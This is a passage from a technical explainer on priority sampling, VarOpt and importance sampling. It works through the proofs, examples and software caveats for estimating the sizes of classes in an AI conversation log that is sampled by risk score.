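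Let τ′ be the kth-highest priority among the other units. If the unit's own priority is below τ′, at least k units beat it and it misses the sample. If its priority is above τ′, it enters the sample and pushes the unit at τ′ down to place k + 1, so τ′ becomes the threshold τ. The unit therefore enters when w/α > τ′, or α < w/τ′, which happens with probability min(1, w/τ′), the smaller of the two numbers. When it enters, its estimated weight is max(w, τ′). Its average estimate is

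min(1, w/τ′) × max(w, τ′) = w.

If w is below τ′, the unit's average estimate is (w/τ′) × τ′ = w. If w is τ′ or more, it is 1 × w = w. This holds whatever the other units' draws were, so the average is also w when all the draws are random. The estimate for any group is the sum of its units' estimates, so it is unbiased too.

For conversation 3, the other priorities are 20, 5, 2.5 and 1.1, and the second-highest is 5. With those draws fixed, conversation 3 had a 2/5 chance of entering the sample and counting as 5, so its estimate averages 2, its true weight. For conversation 2, the second-highest of the other priorities is 10, so it had a 4/10 chance of entering and counting as 10. It wasn't sampled, but its estimate also averages its true weight, 4.

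### The variance

Duffield and colleagues prove that the covariance between any two units' estimated weights, which measures whether they tend to be high or low together, is zero if the sample size k is at least 2. This is surprising because one unit in a fixed-size sample takes a place that another could have had, which could make their errors related.

The proof fixes the random draws of all units except the two, whose weights are w₁ and w₂. Let τ″ be the (k − 1)th-highest priority among the other units. Both units enter the sample exactly when both of their priorities exceed τ″, and τ″ is then the threshold. Their draws are independent, so this happens with probability min(1, w₁/τ″) × min(1, w₂/τ″). The product of their estimated weights is then max(w₁, τ″) × max(w₂, τ″), and it is zero otherwise, so its average is w₁w₂. This equals the product of the two estimates' separate averages,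 so their covariance is zero. The estimates still aren't independent, because they share a threshold.

Because the covariances are zero, the variance for any group is the sum of its members' variances, as in Poisson sampling. With the other draws fixed, a unit lighter than τ′ has p = w/τ′, so the Poisson formula w²(1/p − 1) gives a variance of w(τ′ − w). The staff again divide this by p to estimate it from the sample. Each sampled unit then contributes

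τ × max(0, τ − w),

and the staff add up these contributions over the sampled members of the group. The 2018 version of the paper by Duffield and colleagues prints the formula with an extra factor of w, which their own derivation contradicts.

In the example, conversation 1 contributes nothing because its weight exceeds the threshold. Conversation 3 contributes 5 × (5 − 2) = 15, so the estimated standard deviation is √15, or about 3.9. The actual error was 3.

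An estimate from a priority sample of one unit has infinite variance because the threshold is the second-highest priority in the log, which has no upper limit. Priorities can be arbitrarily large because α can be arbitrarily close to zero. The variance is finite when the sample has two or more units.

### Counting conversations

Network engineers used bytes as the weight because they wanted to estimate total bytes. In an AI audit, the weight is usually a risk score, but the staff usually want to know how many conversations belong to a class. They therefore need to estimate the total of a quantity other than the weight.

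Duffield and colleagues extend the method to any quantity x attached to the units. They multiply each sampled unit's estimated weight by x/w, which gives an estimate of x × max(1, τ/w). The estimate is still unbiased because x/w is fixed for each unit. To count conversations, the staff set x to 1, so each sampled conversation counts as max(1, τ/w) conversations.

In the example, conversation 1 counts as one conversation and conversation 3 as 5/2 = 2.5, so the estimated number of conversations in the log is 3.5. The true number is 5. To estimate the variance of a count, the staff divide each unit's contribution by w². Conversation 3 contributes 15/4 = 3.75, so the estimated standard deviation is about 1.9.

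The company can use the same method for its log of 1,000,000 conversations. Suppose it gives high-scoring conversations a weight of 120, medium-scoring ones 10 and low-scoring ones 1. The weights in the three bands then total 1,200,000, 900,000 and 900,000, which add up to 3,000,000. With 1,000 reviews, the threshold will be close to 3,000,000/1,000 = 3,000. A sampled conversation then counts as about 25 conversations if it comes from the high band, 300 if it comes from the medium band and 3,000 if it comes from the low band. The 400/300/300 split with Poisson sampling gives the same numbers.

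The standard deviations barely change either. They are about 280 for class A, 838 for class B and 1,733 for class C, which consists entirely of low-scoring conversations. The company therefore loses almost no accuracy by fixing the number of reviews at exactly 1,000.

Priority sampling doesn't solve the problem of class C, though. The proof that threshold sampling is best applies only to totals of the weight itself. For a count, the engineer would minimise p + β(1/p − 1), which doesn't include the weight, so the best probability is the same for every conversation. Favouring high scores improves a count only if members of the class tend to have high scores. Neyman had raised the same difficulty about samples kept for unknown questions, and Duffield acknowledged it for internet traffic in 2004.

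When several quantities matter, Duffield and colleagues suggest a compromise weight, such as a weighted sum of the quantities. The company could include the number of conversations as one of its quantities by adding a constant to every risk score. If it adds 3, the average weight in the log, the weights of 120, 10 and 1 become 123, 13 and 4.

| Class | Standard deviation, weights 120/10/1 | Standard deviation, weights 123/13/4 |
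|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 315 |
| B | 838 | 680 |
| C | 1,733 | about 1,225 |

The estimate for class A gets slightly worse, but the other two improve considerably. Adding a constant also protects against scores of exactly zero. A unit with zero weight has zero priority, so it can enter the sample only after every unit with a positive weight, and in a large log it would never be read.

### Ten minutes of traffic

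Duffield and colleagues tested the method on 85,680 flow records from ten minutes of traffic through an internet gateway router. The flows varied enormously in size.

| Application | Flows | Share of flows | Share of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP (file transfers) | 727 | 0.8% | 79.6% |
| Web | 7,787 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| DNS (looking up internet addresses) | 40,767 | 47.6% | 0.1% |
| All traffic | 85,680 | 100% | 100% |

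A single file transfer of 3.4 gigabytes made up 79% of all the bytes. A uniform sample of 1,000 flows has only about a one in 86 chance of including it. Estimates of total traffic from samples that miss it average about a fifth of the true total. In the rare samples that include it, the estimate counts the transfer almost 86 times and is about 68 times the true total.

The researchers also tried weighted sampling with replacement, which makes k separate draws in proportion to size and can pick the same flow repeatedly. About 79% of those draws pick the one huge transfer, and the first DNS flow appears after more than 1,000 draws on average. Priority sampling selects the huge transfer only once, and it needed about a thirtieth as many samples to include a DNS flow.

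Another test used an 8-by-8 traffic matrix, in which each of the 64 entries is the traffic from one input to one output of the router. Priority sampling reached an error of about 1% with roughly 150 samples, whereas weighted sampling with replacement needed about 3,000. The error was the sum of the errors in all 64 entries divided by the total traffic. It mainly reflects the large entries, so it can be 1% even when the estimates for small entries are very poor.

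Threshold sampling and priority sampling gave very similar results, and neither was consistently better. Fixing the sample size therefore did not noticeably worsen the results in this test.

These results are for bytes, and the comparison could look very different for counts. If engineers had wanted to estimate the number of DNS flows, a uniform sample of 1,000 flows would have contained about 476 of them and given an estimate with a standard deviation of about 3%. A sample weighted by bytes would have contained far fewer, because DNS flows are tiny.

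### How close the method is to the best possible

Duffield and colleagues proved that no method of drawing k units, even one tailored to the particular weights in the log, can give unbiased estimates with a smaller total variance than threshold sampling with an expected k units. They conjectured that priority sampling with k + 1 units does at least as well.

Szegedy (2005), in *Near optimality of the priority sampling procedure*, proved the conjecture that the total variance of a priority sample of k units is never larger than that of threshold sampling with an expected k − 1 units. If a company can read 1,000 conversations, priority sampling therefore gives a total variance no larger than the best possible method would give with 999.

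He also proved that the variance of the estimated total weight is at most W²/(k − 1), where W is the true total weight. The standard deviation is therefore at most W/√(k − 1), or about 3.2% of the total for a sample of 1,000 units, however unequal the weights are. Alon, Duffield and colleagues had conjectured this bound in *Estimating arbitrary subset sums with few probes*. They reasoned that equal weights are the worst case because very heavy units are almost certain to be sampled.

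Szegedy's proof takes several pages of integrals. In 2024, Daliri and colleagues published a much shorter proof of the W²/(k − 1) bound, though not of the comparison with threshold sampling. Their argument has four steps:

1. With the other draws fixed, a unit's variance is w(τ′ − w) or zero, so it is never more than wτ′.
2. Each of the k sampled units counts as at least τ, so the estimated total is at least kτ. The estimated total is W on average, so the average of τ is at most W/k.
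3. τ′ is the threshold for a priority sample of k − 1 units drawn from all the other units. By step 2, its average is at most W/(k − 1).
4. Each unit's variance is therefore at most wW/(k − 1). Adding these up over the log gives W²/(k − 1).

Priority sampling works poorly for some sets of weights. Suppose a ledger contains ten enormous invoices and hundreds of tiny ones, and the auditor can check eleven. The sample will almost always include all ten enormous invoices, leaving one place for the tiny ones. This is close to the single-unit sample with infinite variance. Duffield and colleagues calculate that the variance for a tiny invoice is then about ln(r) times the variance under threshold sampling, where r is the ratio of the large weight to the small one. For a ratio of a million, that factor is about 14. If the auditor can check a few more invoices, the disadvantage nearly disappears.

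Szegedy's theorem is about the sum of the variances of all the units, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular group. Later researchers studied the average variance over groups of a given size. The theorem also applies to estimates of weight, not counts. In the million-conversation log, the estimate of the total risk score has a standard deviation of about 3% of the true total, but for the estimated number of conversations in class C, the standard deviation is 173% of the true number.

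### Other ways to rank the units

The argument based on fixing the other units' draws works for many sampling methods besides priority sampling. *Sketch-Based Estimation of Subpopulation-Weight* (Cohen and Kaplan, 2008) considers any method that gives each unit an independent random rank that depends on its weight, then keeps the k units with the lowest ranks. Cohen and Kaplan call the result a bottom-k sketch. Priority sampling is the case where the rank is α/w, the inverse of the priority.

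Let r be the (k + 1)th-lowest rank. For each sampled unit, the staff calculate the chance that a unit of its weight would get a rank below r, then divide the unit's value by that chance as if it were the inclusion probability. Cohen and Kaplan call this rank conditioning. It lets the staff treat each unit as if it came from a Poisson sample, as *What you can do with Coordinated Samples* (2012) explains. The estimates are unbiased and have zero covariance for the same reasons as in priority sampling.

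One alternative is to set the rank to −ln(α)/w. This is equivalent to drawing units one at a time without replacement, in proportion to weight. The chance of a rank below r is 1 − e^(−wr), so a sampled unit counts as 1/(1 − e^(−wr)) units, and its estimated weight is w/(1 − e^(−wr)).

With the same weights and draws as before, the ranks are about 0.069, 0.056, 0.805, 0.916 and 0.105. The reviewer now reads conversations 1 and 2, and r is conversation 5's rank, 0.105. The two sampled conversations have estimated weights of 15.4 and 11.6, or 27.0 in total, compared with the true 18. They count as about 1.5 and 2.9 conversations, or 4.4 in total, compared with the true 5. A single small sample doesn't indicate which method is better.

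Szegedy's theorem implies that priority sampling has nearly the smallest total variance in this family. In Cohen and Kaplan's simulations with skewed weights, however, the two methods performed almost identically, and the alternative has practical advantages. Its confidence intervals were considerably narrower than those then available for priority sampling. If the total weight of the log is known, as it would be when every conversation has a score, a more elaborate estimator uses it to reduce the variance further. The estimated weights then add up to the true total in every sample, and the improvement is greatest for large groups.

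The alternative also makes it easier to sample users by their combined risk. Software can draw a rank for each conversation as it arrives and give each user the lowest rank among their conversations. That lowest rank has the same distribution as a single rank drawn using the user's total weight, so the software can select users before computing their totals. It then makes a second pass through the log to add up the weights of the selected users.

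### Drawing the sample from a live log

Software can draw a priority sample while the log is still growing. It keeps a list of the k + 1 units with the highest priorities so far. It adds each new unit to the list, then drops the one with the lowest priority, so the list always gives a valid priority sample of the log so far. Duffield and colleagues also describe a faster version with room for 2k + 2 units. When the list is full, the software discards all but the k + 1 units with the highest priorities, then refills it, so the average work per unit doesn't grow with the size of the sample.

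A company with many servers can run priority sampling separately on each one. For a sample of 1,000, each server keeps its 1,001 highest-priority records, and the company merges the lists and keeps the 1,001 highest overall. The result is the same as if one server had processed the entire log.

The random numbers can come from a hash function, which turns a unit's identifier into a number that looks random. Every server then calculates the same α for the same unit, and an outside auditor can check the draw afterwards. Thorup proved that even a very simple hash function gives good accuracy, as long as the hash values of any two units behave like independent random numbers. The company should keep the function's settings secret until after the draw, because anyone who knows them could predict which units will have high priorities.

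If the company keeps the whole log, it can store every conversation's priority rather than only the highest 1,001. Alon and colleagues use stored priorities to draw a new sample from any group that software can recognise. In their example, an analyst wants to estimate the combined salaries of everyone whose surname ends in "son". She goes through a table of people in descending order of priority until she has found 102 with such a surname. The first 101 are her sample, and the priority of the 102nd sets the threshold. The standard deviation of her estimate is at most about 10% of the total, however unequal the salaries are. Similarly, the company could have its staff read the Portuguese conversations with the highest priorities, even if few of those conversations were in the original sample.

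Alon and colleagues require that the choice of group not depend on the priorities. Staff can break this rule without noticing if they define a class because of a striking case they read in the sample. They ask about the class only because that case was sampled, so their estimates for it will tend to be too high.

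## Variance-optimal sampling, 2007 to 2011

Priority sampling needs at most one extra sampled unit to match the smallest possible sum of variances over all the units in a log. But auditors usually want totals for groups of units, and the variance of a group's estimated total also depends on whether its members' errors tend to cancel. In 2007, Szegedy and Thorup worked out which methods do best for groups chosen later. *Variance optimal sampling based estimation of subset sums* (Cohen, Duffield and colleagues, 2008) presented VarOpt, which achieves the best possible result and works on a log that is still growing.

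### The average variance over groups

No sampling method is best for every group. For example, a reviewer who can read two of the five conversations with weights 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1 could decide always to read the one with weight 4. Its estimated weight would then have no variance, but she could read only one of the other four.

Szegedy and Thorup therefore consider every group of m units in a log of n units and average the variances of the groups' estimated totals. A method is "variance-optimal" if no other unbiased method with the same number of samples has a smaller average.

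This average depends on only two properties of the method. One is the sum of the variances of all the units' estimated weights, written ΣV. The other is the variance of the estimated grand total, written VΣ. The formula is

Average variance = (m/n) × [(n − m)/(n − 1) × ΣV + (m − 1)/(n − 1) × VΣ].

The proof starts from the variance of one group's estimated total, which is the sum of its members' variances plus the covariances between all pairs of members, counting each pair in both orders. A random group of m units contains any particular unit with probability m/n, and any particular pair with probability m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The average variance over all groups of m units is therefore m/n times the sum of the variances in the log, plus m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) times the sum of the covariances. The variances add up to ΣV, and the covariances add up to VΣ − ΣV. Substituting these and rearranging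 gives the formula.

The average variance for groups of a given size is a weighted sum of ΣV, the sum of the variances of the individual items' estimates, and VΣ, the variance of the estimated grand total. The weights are never negative, so a method that minimises both ΣV and VΣ has the smallest average variance for every group size. Threshold sampling already minimises ΣV. The smallest possible VΣ is zero, when the estimated grand total is correct in every sample.

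The software can achieve both minima at once by using threshold sampling's probabilities and always selecting exactly k units. Suppose h units have weights of at least τ. The lighter units have inclusion probabilities of w/τ, which add up to k − h, so their weights add up to (k − h)τ. Every sample contains k − h of them and counts each as τ, so their estimated total equals their true total.

In the example, τ is 8. Every sample contains the conversation of weight 10 and one of the others, which counts as 8, so the estimated total is always 18 and VΣ is zero. ΣV is 4 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 7 + 1 × 7 = 42. With independent selection, VΣ would also be 42, and the average variance for a group of two conversations would be 16.8. With VΣ at zero, that average is 12.6.

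The restriction to unbiased methods rules out reading only the top scores. If the reviewer read the two heaviest conversations and counted the others as zero, the squared errors for the five conversations would add up to only 2² + 1² + 1² = 6, compared with 42, but the estimate for any group of light conversations would always be zero. Szegedy and Thorup call this unfair. They also point out that biases accumulate when people add estimates together, as a company might do with a year of daily logs.

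### Three conditions

Systematic sampling, an old survey method, already achieves the optimal average. The statistician lays the units end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its inclusion probability, then picks a random starting point and takes the units found at steps of 1.

Systematic sampling can give results that depend heavily on the order of the log. With equal weights and a rate of one in 1,000, the reviewer reads every thousandth conversation. If an automated test happens to produce every thousandth conversation, her sample consists entirely of tests or contains none. She then estimates that the log has either 1,000,000 tests or zero, when the true number is 1,000. Her estimate for this group is far off either way, even though the average variance over all groups is still as small as possible.

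Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring three things of a VarOpt sample:

1. Each unit has an inclusion probability of min(1, w/τ), and counts as max(w, τ) if sampled.
2. The sample contains exactly k units.
3. No two units' estimated weights have a positive covariance.

### Adding one conversation at a time

The software keeps k units, each with an adjusted weight, which at first is simply the unit's own weight. When a new unit arrives, it does the following:

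1. Add the new unit, so that there are k + 1.
2. Find the τ for which the values of min(1, adjusted weight/τ) add up to k.
3. Drop one unit at random. The chance of dropping each unit is 1 minus its value from step 2, and these chances add up to 1.
4. Raise every remaining adjusted weight that is below τ to τ.

With k = 2, the first two conversations, which have weights 10 and 4, fill the sample. The table shows what happens as the other three arrive.

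| New weight | Adjusted weights before the drop | New τ | Chance of dropping each | Adjusted weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 4, 2 | 6 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 10, 6 |
| 1 | 10, 6, 1 | 7 | 0, 1/7, 6/7 | 10, 7 |
| 1 | 10, 7, 1 | 8 | 0, 1/8, 7/8 | 10, 8 |

The conversation with weight 2 survives the three steps with probability 1/3 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 1/4, which equals 2/8, as condition 1 requires.

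A heavy unit can lose its guaranteed place as the log grows. If a sixth conversation arrives with weight 5, the software must keep two of three conversations, whose adjusted weights are 10, 8 and 5. The new τ is 11.5, so the conversation of weight 10 now has a 13% chance of being dropped. The two that remain count as 11.5 each, which again gives the correct total of 23.

In 1982, the statistician M. T. Chao published a procedure that draws samples with exactly the same probabilities but calculates them from the original weights. Cohen and colleagues' version treats adjusted weights as if they were original ones, so the software does not need to keep any information about the units it has dropped. If all the weights are equal, the result is an ordinary uniform sample.

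Reviewers should wait for the final sample before reading. If a million conversations arrive in random order, about 7,900 of them enter a sample of 1,000 at some point, and the software later drops about 6,900 of these.

### Merging samples from several servers

Each server can draw its own VarOpt sample. The company then pools the sampled units, with their adjusted weights, and draws a VarOpt sample of k units from the pool. Cohen and colleagues prove that this second sample is a VarOpt sample of the whole log, provided that every server keeps at least k units, or all of its units if it has fewer.

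The estimates remain unbiased because an unbiased estimate of an unbiased estimate is unbiased. It is harder to show that the inclusion probabilities are right. Each server's list of adjusted weights is the same whichever units the software draws, because the heavy units keep their own weights and all the others have that server's τ. The final τ is therefore the same in every case. A unit in the final sample has adjusted weight max(w, τ), so for its estimate to be unbiased, its inclusion probability must be w/max(w, τ), which equals min(1, w/τ).

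Suppose one server has the conversations of weights 10, 4 and 2, and another has the two of weight 1. The first server keeps two conversations, with adjusted weights of 10 and 6, and the second keeps both of its conversations. The pooled weights are 10, 6, 1 and 1, which give τ = 8 again. The conversation of weight 4 is kept on its server with probability 2/3 and then in the pool with probability 6/8, so its overall probability is 1/2, as it should be.

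### Guarantees for a single group

Average variance can be low even when some groups have very high variance. Condition 3 prevents this by ruling out positive covariances, so the variance for any group is at most the sum of its members' variances, which is the variance under threshold sampling. VarOpt is therefore at least as accurate as threshold sampling for every group, as well as on average.

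Each member's variance is at most wτ, and τ is at most W/k, where W is the total weight of the log. A group's variance is therefore at most its weight times W/k. With 1,000 reviews, the estimate for a group that holds 1% of the log's weight has a standard deviation of at most 32% of the group's true total.

Staff can estimate the variance from the sample with the same formula as for priority sampling. The estimate is slightly too large on average, which is the safer error for an auditor.

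Cohen and colleagues also prove that the sample is no more likely to miss every member of a class than it would be with independent selection, so the rule of three still works when reviewers find no cases. Similar limits apply to the chance of finding far too many or too few cases. For example, if the sample should contain 10 members of a class on average, the chance that it contains 20 or more is at most 2.1%.

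Several procedures meet the three conditions, and a company can choose the one that best suits the groups it already knows about. In *Structure-Aware Sampling*, Cohen, Cormode and Duffield (2011) build a VarOpt sample by repeatedly comparing two undecided units. If their inclusion probabilities add up to less than 1, one unit gets the combined probability and the other drops out. Otherwise, one enters the sample and the other keeps the remaining probability. Any order of comparisons is valid, so the software can compare conversations from the same week first. If a week should contribute 19.2 conversations on average, the sample will then contain 19 or 20 from that week. A class defined later benefits only if it happens to follow the known groups.

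### The Netflix experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested VarOpt on data from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The data covered 17,770 titles reviewed by about 500,000 people, and each title's weight was its number of reviews. They drew samples of 1,000 titles and estimated the number of reviews for groups of titles released in the same 1-, 2-, 5- or 10-year period. They repeated this 500 times for each method and summed the squared errors over all the groups.

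For single titles, VarOpt and priority sampling had nearly the same total squared error. As the groups got larger, VarOpt's error fell, while priority sampling's stayed level because its estimates have zero covariance. The published chart's scale runs from 0.00025 to 0.00055, so the best and worst results differ by a factor of 2.2 at most.

The benefit shrinks as an analyst divides the data more finely. If she randomly assigns units to q groups, a method with VΣ = 0 reduces the summed variance by a fraction 1/q on average. With two groups, it halves the variance. For the 64 entries of the traffic matrix used to test priority sampling, the expected reduction is 1/64, which Szegedy and Thorup describe as "hardly measurable".

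VarOpt also beat both versions of sampling one unit at a time without replacement. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which that method does much worse. Suppose a sample of 1,000 is drawn from a log with 999 heavy conversations and many light ones that together weigh as much as one heavy conversation. VarOpt selects all 999 heavy conversations and one light one. Sampling one at a time selects about seven light conversations, so it misses several heavy ones.

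### Software

Apache DataSketches, an open-source library for summarising large streams of data, includes VarOpt. The library's *VarOpt Sampling Sketches* describes estimates for any chosen subset as having "provably minimal variance". This is too strong, because the proof of optimality applies to the average over subsets. For a particular subset, VarOpt is guaranteed only to be no worse than threshold sampling.

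Apache DataSketches' *VarOpt Sampling Java Example* draws 100 words each from *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet*, weighted by how often each word occurs, and merges the two samples. It then estimates how many times words of more than seven letters occur in the plays. The estimate is 2,242, with bounds of 594 and 5,612. The range is wide because the estimate comes from only four sampled words, each counted as about 561 occurrences. The bounds are intended to be two standard deviations from the estimate. In *Class VarOptItemsSketch&lt;T&gt;*, Malkin and Lang describe the method for computing them as heuristic and intended to be conservative.

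Merging samples from different servers can leave fewer units than a company expects. Suppose a busy server has a total weight of 900,000, a quiet one has 100,000, and each keeps 100 light units, so their thresholds are 9,000 and 1,000. All the light units in a valid merged sample must count equally, so the final threshold has to be at least 9,000. Since 1,000,000/9,000 is about 111, only 111 of the 200 units can stay. Apache DataSketches reduces the sample size k until the merged sample is valid. A company can be sure of having 1,000 units after merging if every server keeps 1,000.

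Counting conversations also requires their original weights. The DataSketches merging code overwrites the weights of light units with −1, so the company should store the risk score in each conversation's record.

The Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *VarOpt Sampling Algorithm* (2023) keeps the weight it was given, but after a merge this is the adjusted weight from the first server. In the two-server example, the conversation of weight 2 could have an adjusted weight of 6 on the first server and 8 after the merge. It should then count as 8/2 = 4 conversations, but dividing by the stored weight would give 8/6, or about 1.3.

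The package's documentation includes a test on a million simulated data packets, with a sample of 10,000. The estimated total size is exact apart from rounding. The average error is 0.73% for three groups defined by colour and 1.62% for three defined by protocol.

### How much it helps with rare classes

With independent selection, VΣ equals ΣV, so the average variance for groups of m units is (m/n) × ΣV. VarOpt reduces this average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − m). The factor is about 1.001 for a class of 1,000 in a log of 1,000,000, about 1.11 for a class that makes up a tenth of the log, and about 2 for one that makes up half.

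The improvement is therefore greatest for large classes, where auditors need it least. With equal weights and 1,000 reviews, the estimated size of a class that makes up half the log has a standard deviation of 4.5% under independent selection and 3.2% under VarOpt. At the extreme, VarOpt estimates the grand total exactly, but a company that has scored every conversation can get that total by adding up the scores.

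The next table compares this improvement with the effect of changing the weights. It shows the approximate standard deviations for the three classes of 1,000 conversations, assuming the log arrives in random order.

| Class | Independent selection, weights 120/10/1 | VarOpt, weights 120/10/1 | VarOpt, weights 123/13/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 278 | 314 |
| B | 838 | 837 | 679 |
| C | 1,732 | 1,731 | 1,224 |

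Switching to VarOpt changes the results by less than 1%, while adding a constant of 3 to every weight has a much larger effect. A company that cares about rare classes should therefore put its effort into choosing the weights.

Before VarOpt existed, Szegedy and Thorup predicted that even if somebody found a better method than priority sampling for streams, it was "not going to help us much". A priority sample drawn with a hash function is also easier for an outsider to check, because a VarOpt draw depends on the order in which records arrived and on every record dropped earlier.

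### Counting with risk scores as weights

As with threshold sampling, the optimality proof covers totals of the weight, not counts. With weights of 120, 10 and 1, VarOpt estimates the total risk score exactly, but its estimate of the number of conversations in the log has a standard deviation of about 42,000, or 4%.

Cohen and colleagues do extend their result to some other quantities. They give the example of a survey of household income in which the statistician knows only a rough figure for each address. She uses the rough figure as the weight and learns the real income when she samples the household. Suppose each real income is the rough figure times a random multiplier, and that the multipliers are independent draws from a single distribution. The variance of the estimated total income, averaged over the possible multipliers, is then

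(variance of the multiplier) × ΣV + (average multiplier)² × VΣ.

The reasoning is similar to the proof of the average-variance formula. Each household's variance is multiplied by the square of its multiplier, and each covariance by the product of two independent multipliers. VarOpt minimises both ΣV and VΣ, so it also minimises this expression.

The assumption could be reasonable for some questions about an AI log. Suppose a company weights conversations by number of messages and later wants to know how many messages contained a refusal. If the share of refusals varies the same way in short and long conversations, VarOpt is the best choice.

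Counting conversations with risk scores as weights breaks the assumption that all multipliers come from the same distribution. Each member of the class has a value of 1, so its multiplier is 1/w, where w is its weight. The multiplier is 1/120 for a high-scoring member, 1/10 for a medium-scoring one and 1 for a low-scoring one. Non-members have a multiplier of zero. The possible multipliers therefore depend on the weight unless every weight is equal.

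For counts, a uniform sample is again optimal. It gives a standard deviation of about 1,000, calculated as the square root of the variance averaged over all possible classes of 1,000 conversations. Weights of 120, 10 and 1 give about 1,650, because 90% of the log is low-scoring and so most possible classes consist mainly of low-scoring conversations.

Cohen and colleagues justify averaging over all groups by assuming that nobody has any information about which groups will matter. An auditor who favours high-scoring conversations assumes that she has some information about which groups will matter.

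## Sampling by predicted risk, 1995 to 2026

A risk score gives an auditor some information about which conversations will matter later, but she still has to decide how heavily to rely on it. Statisticians study this decision as importance sampling. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes it as estimating a property of one distribution from observations drawn from another, with weights to correct for the difference. Researchers first used it to estimate small probabilities in 1950, in work on nuclear shielding.

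Importance sampling of an AI log means choosing the inclusion probabilities. The inverse-probability estimate is unbiased whatever positive values the auditor chooses, so a bad choice affects only the variance, but it can increase the variance enormously. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but warns that it can also give an infinite variance.

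### The square-root rule

Suppose the company wants to count one known class, and software gives each conversation a probability q of belonging to it. Under Poisson sampling, a member with inclusion probability p adds 1/p − 1 to the variance of the count, and a non-member adds nothing. Nobody knows yet which conversations are members, but on average each one adds q(1/p − 1). The expected variance is therefore

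Σ q/p − Σ q, summed over the whole log.

Only the first sum depends on p. A small increase in one conversation's p reduces that sum by q/p² times the increase. At the best allocation, moving a little probability from one conversation to another can't reduce the sum, so q/p² must be the same for all conversations. This makes p proportional to √q. A conversation 100 times as likely as another to belong to the class should therefore have 10 times the chance of selection.

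*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) proves this rule for a system that finds matching records, such as photographs of hummingbirds, in a large dataset when people can check only a limited number. The paper calls sampling in proportion to q "overconfident", and it is no better than uniform sampling, which ignores the score. If p is proportional to q, then q/p is the same for every conversation, and the first sum equals the size of the log times the expected size of the class, divided by the budget. The sum has the same value under uniform sampling.

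The table shows what happens if the company knows class A's share of each risk band and uses it as q in different ways.

| Inclusion probability | High reviews | Medium reviews | Low reviews | Standard deviation for class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 10 | 90 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to √q | 339 | 322 | 339 | 278 |
| Proportional to q | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the last row, staff read only 10 of the 900,000 low-scoring conversations, so each one they read counts as 90,000. Only 10 of all 900,000 belong to class A, but they cause 90% of the variance.

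For rare classes, the square-root rule is Neyman's allocation applied to single conversations, because the spread √(q(1 − q)) is close to √q. The earlier examples used weights of 120, 10 and 1, which are near the square roots for class A, in the ratio 90 to 9.5 to 1. The probabilities are in the ratio 8,100 to 90 to 1, so a company that used them as weights would rely far too heavily on its score.

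Statisticians who survey businesses use a similar rule. They often know a firm's size but can't predict its answers exactly, and their uncertainty usually grows more slowly than the firm's size. *The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling* cites the statistician Brewer's suggestion to select firms in proportion to size raised to the power 3/4, and reports that few surveys have done so.

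The square-root rule is optimal only if the score is calibrated, or at least proportional to the true probability. If a score is calibrated, then, for example, 60% of the items with a score of 0.6 belong to the class (Marchant and Rubinstein, *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, 2017). According to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), scores that match the true labels exactly "essentially never occur in practice".

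### When the score misses the class

Suppose the company samples in proportion to class A's probabilities and later asks about class C, whose 1,000 members all have low scores. The staff expect to read only 10 low-scoring conversations, so in about 99% of samples they find no case of class C and estimate a total of zero. In nearly all the other samples, they find one case and estimate 90,000. The estimates still average 1,000, but their standard deviation is about 9,500.

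The usual standard error doesn't reveal this, because it is zero whenever the staff find no cases. Hesterberg suggests checking the effective sample size, which doesn't require labels. If each sampled conversation's weight is the number of conversations it represents, the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a class unrelated to the score, this is roughly the number of reviews that a uniform sample would need for the same accuracy.

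The effective sample size is about 12 with the 900/90/10 split and about 370 with the 400/300/300 split. The company can calculate these numbers before anyone reads a conversation, and it should reconsider the design if the result is as low as 12.

Hesterberg also gives an example of a design that works very well for one estimate and very badly for another. The first estimate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. Drawing from a normal distribution centred on 2.326 instead of zero makes the variance 37 times smaller than with ordinary sampling. Estimating the variable's average from the same draws makes the variance 1,433 times larger than with ordinary sampling.

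### Reserving part of the budget for a uniform sample

Hesterberg's remedy is a defensive mixture, which takes a fraction *a* of the draws from the original distribution and the rest from the one designed for the rare event. For a log, this means drawing a fraction *a* of the sampled records uniformly at random.

Suppose the log has n conversations, the budget is k reviews, and a share a of the budget goes to uniform sampling. Every conversation then has an inclusion probability of at least ak/n, however low its risk score. Each member of a class therefore adds at most n/(ak) − 1 to the variance of the estimated count, compared with n/k − 1 in a uniform sample of k conversations. When k is small compared with n, the ratio of these two numbers is close to 1/a. With 1,000 reviews, a million conversations and a = 1/2, the numbers are 1,999 and 999, so the variance for any class defined later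 is at most about twice that of a uniform sample, and the standard deviation is at most about 1.4 times as large.

The next table shows the 400/300/300 split mixed with different shares of uniform sampling. The last column is the 95% upper limit on the size of a class if the staff find no cases of it.

| Uniform share | Expected reviews (high/medium/low) | Class A | Class B | Class C | Upper limit if no cases |
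|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400/300/300 | 280 | 838 | 1,732 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 361/279/360 | 279 | 781 | 1,581 | 7,500 |
| 50% | 205/195/600 | 315 | 680 | 1,224 | 4,500 |
| 100% | 10/90/900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A 10% share does not worsen the estimate for class A, because the 400/300/300 split was already slightly too concentrated on the high band. The half-and-half design is the one the company got earlier by adding 3 to the weights of 120, 10 and 1. It estimates class B better than either of its two parts does alone. Class C is still hard to count, and the staff find none of it in 51% of samples.

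Adding a constant c to every weight has the same effect as drawing a share c/(c + average weight) of the sample uniformly, as long as no weight is large enough to make selection certain. A company that uses priority sampling or VarOpt can therefore add the safeguard by changing the weights instead of drawing two samples.

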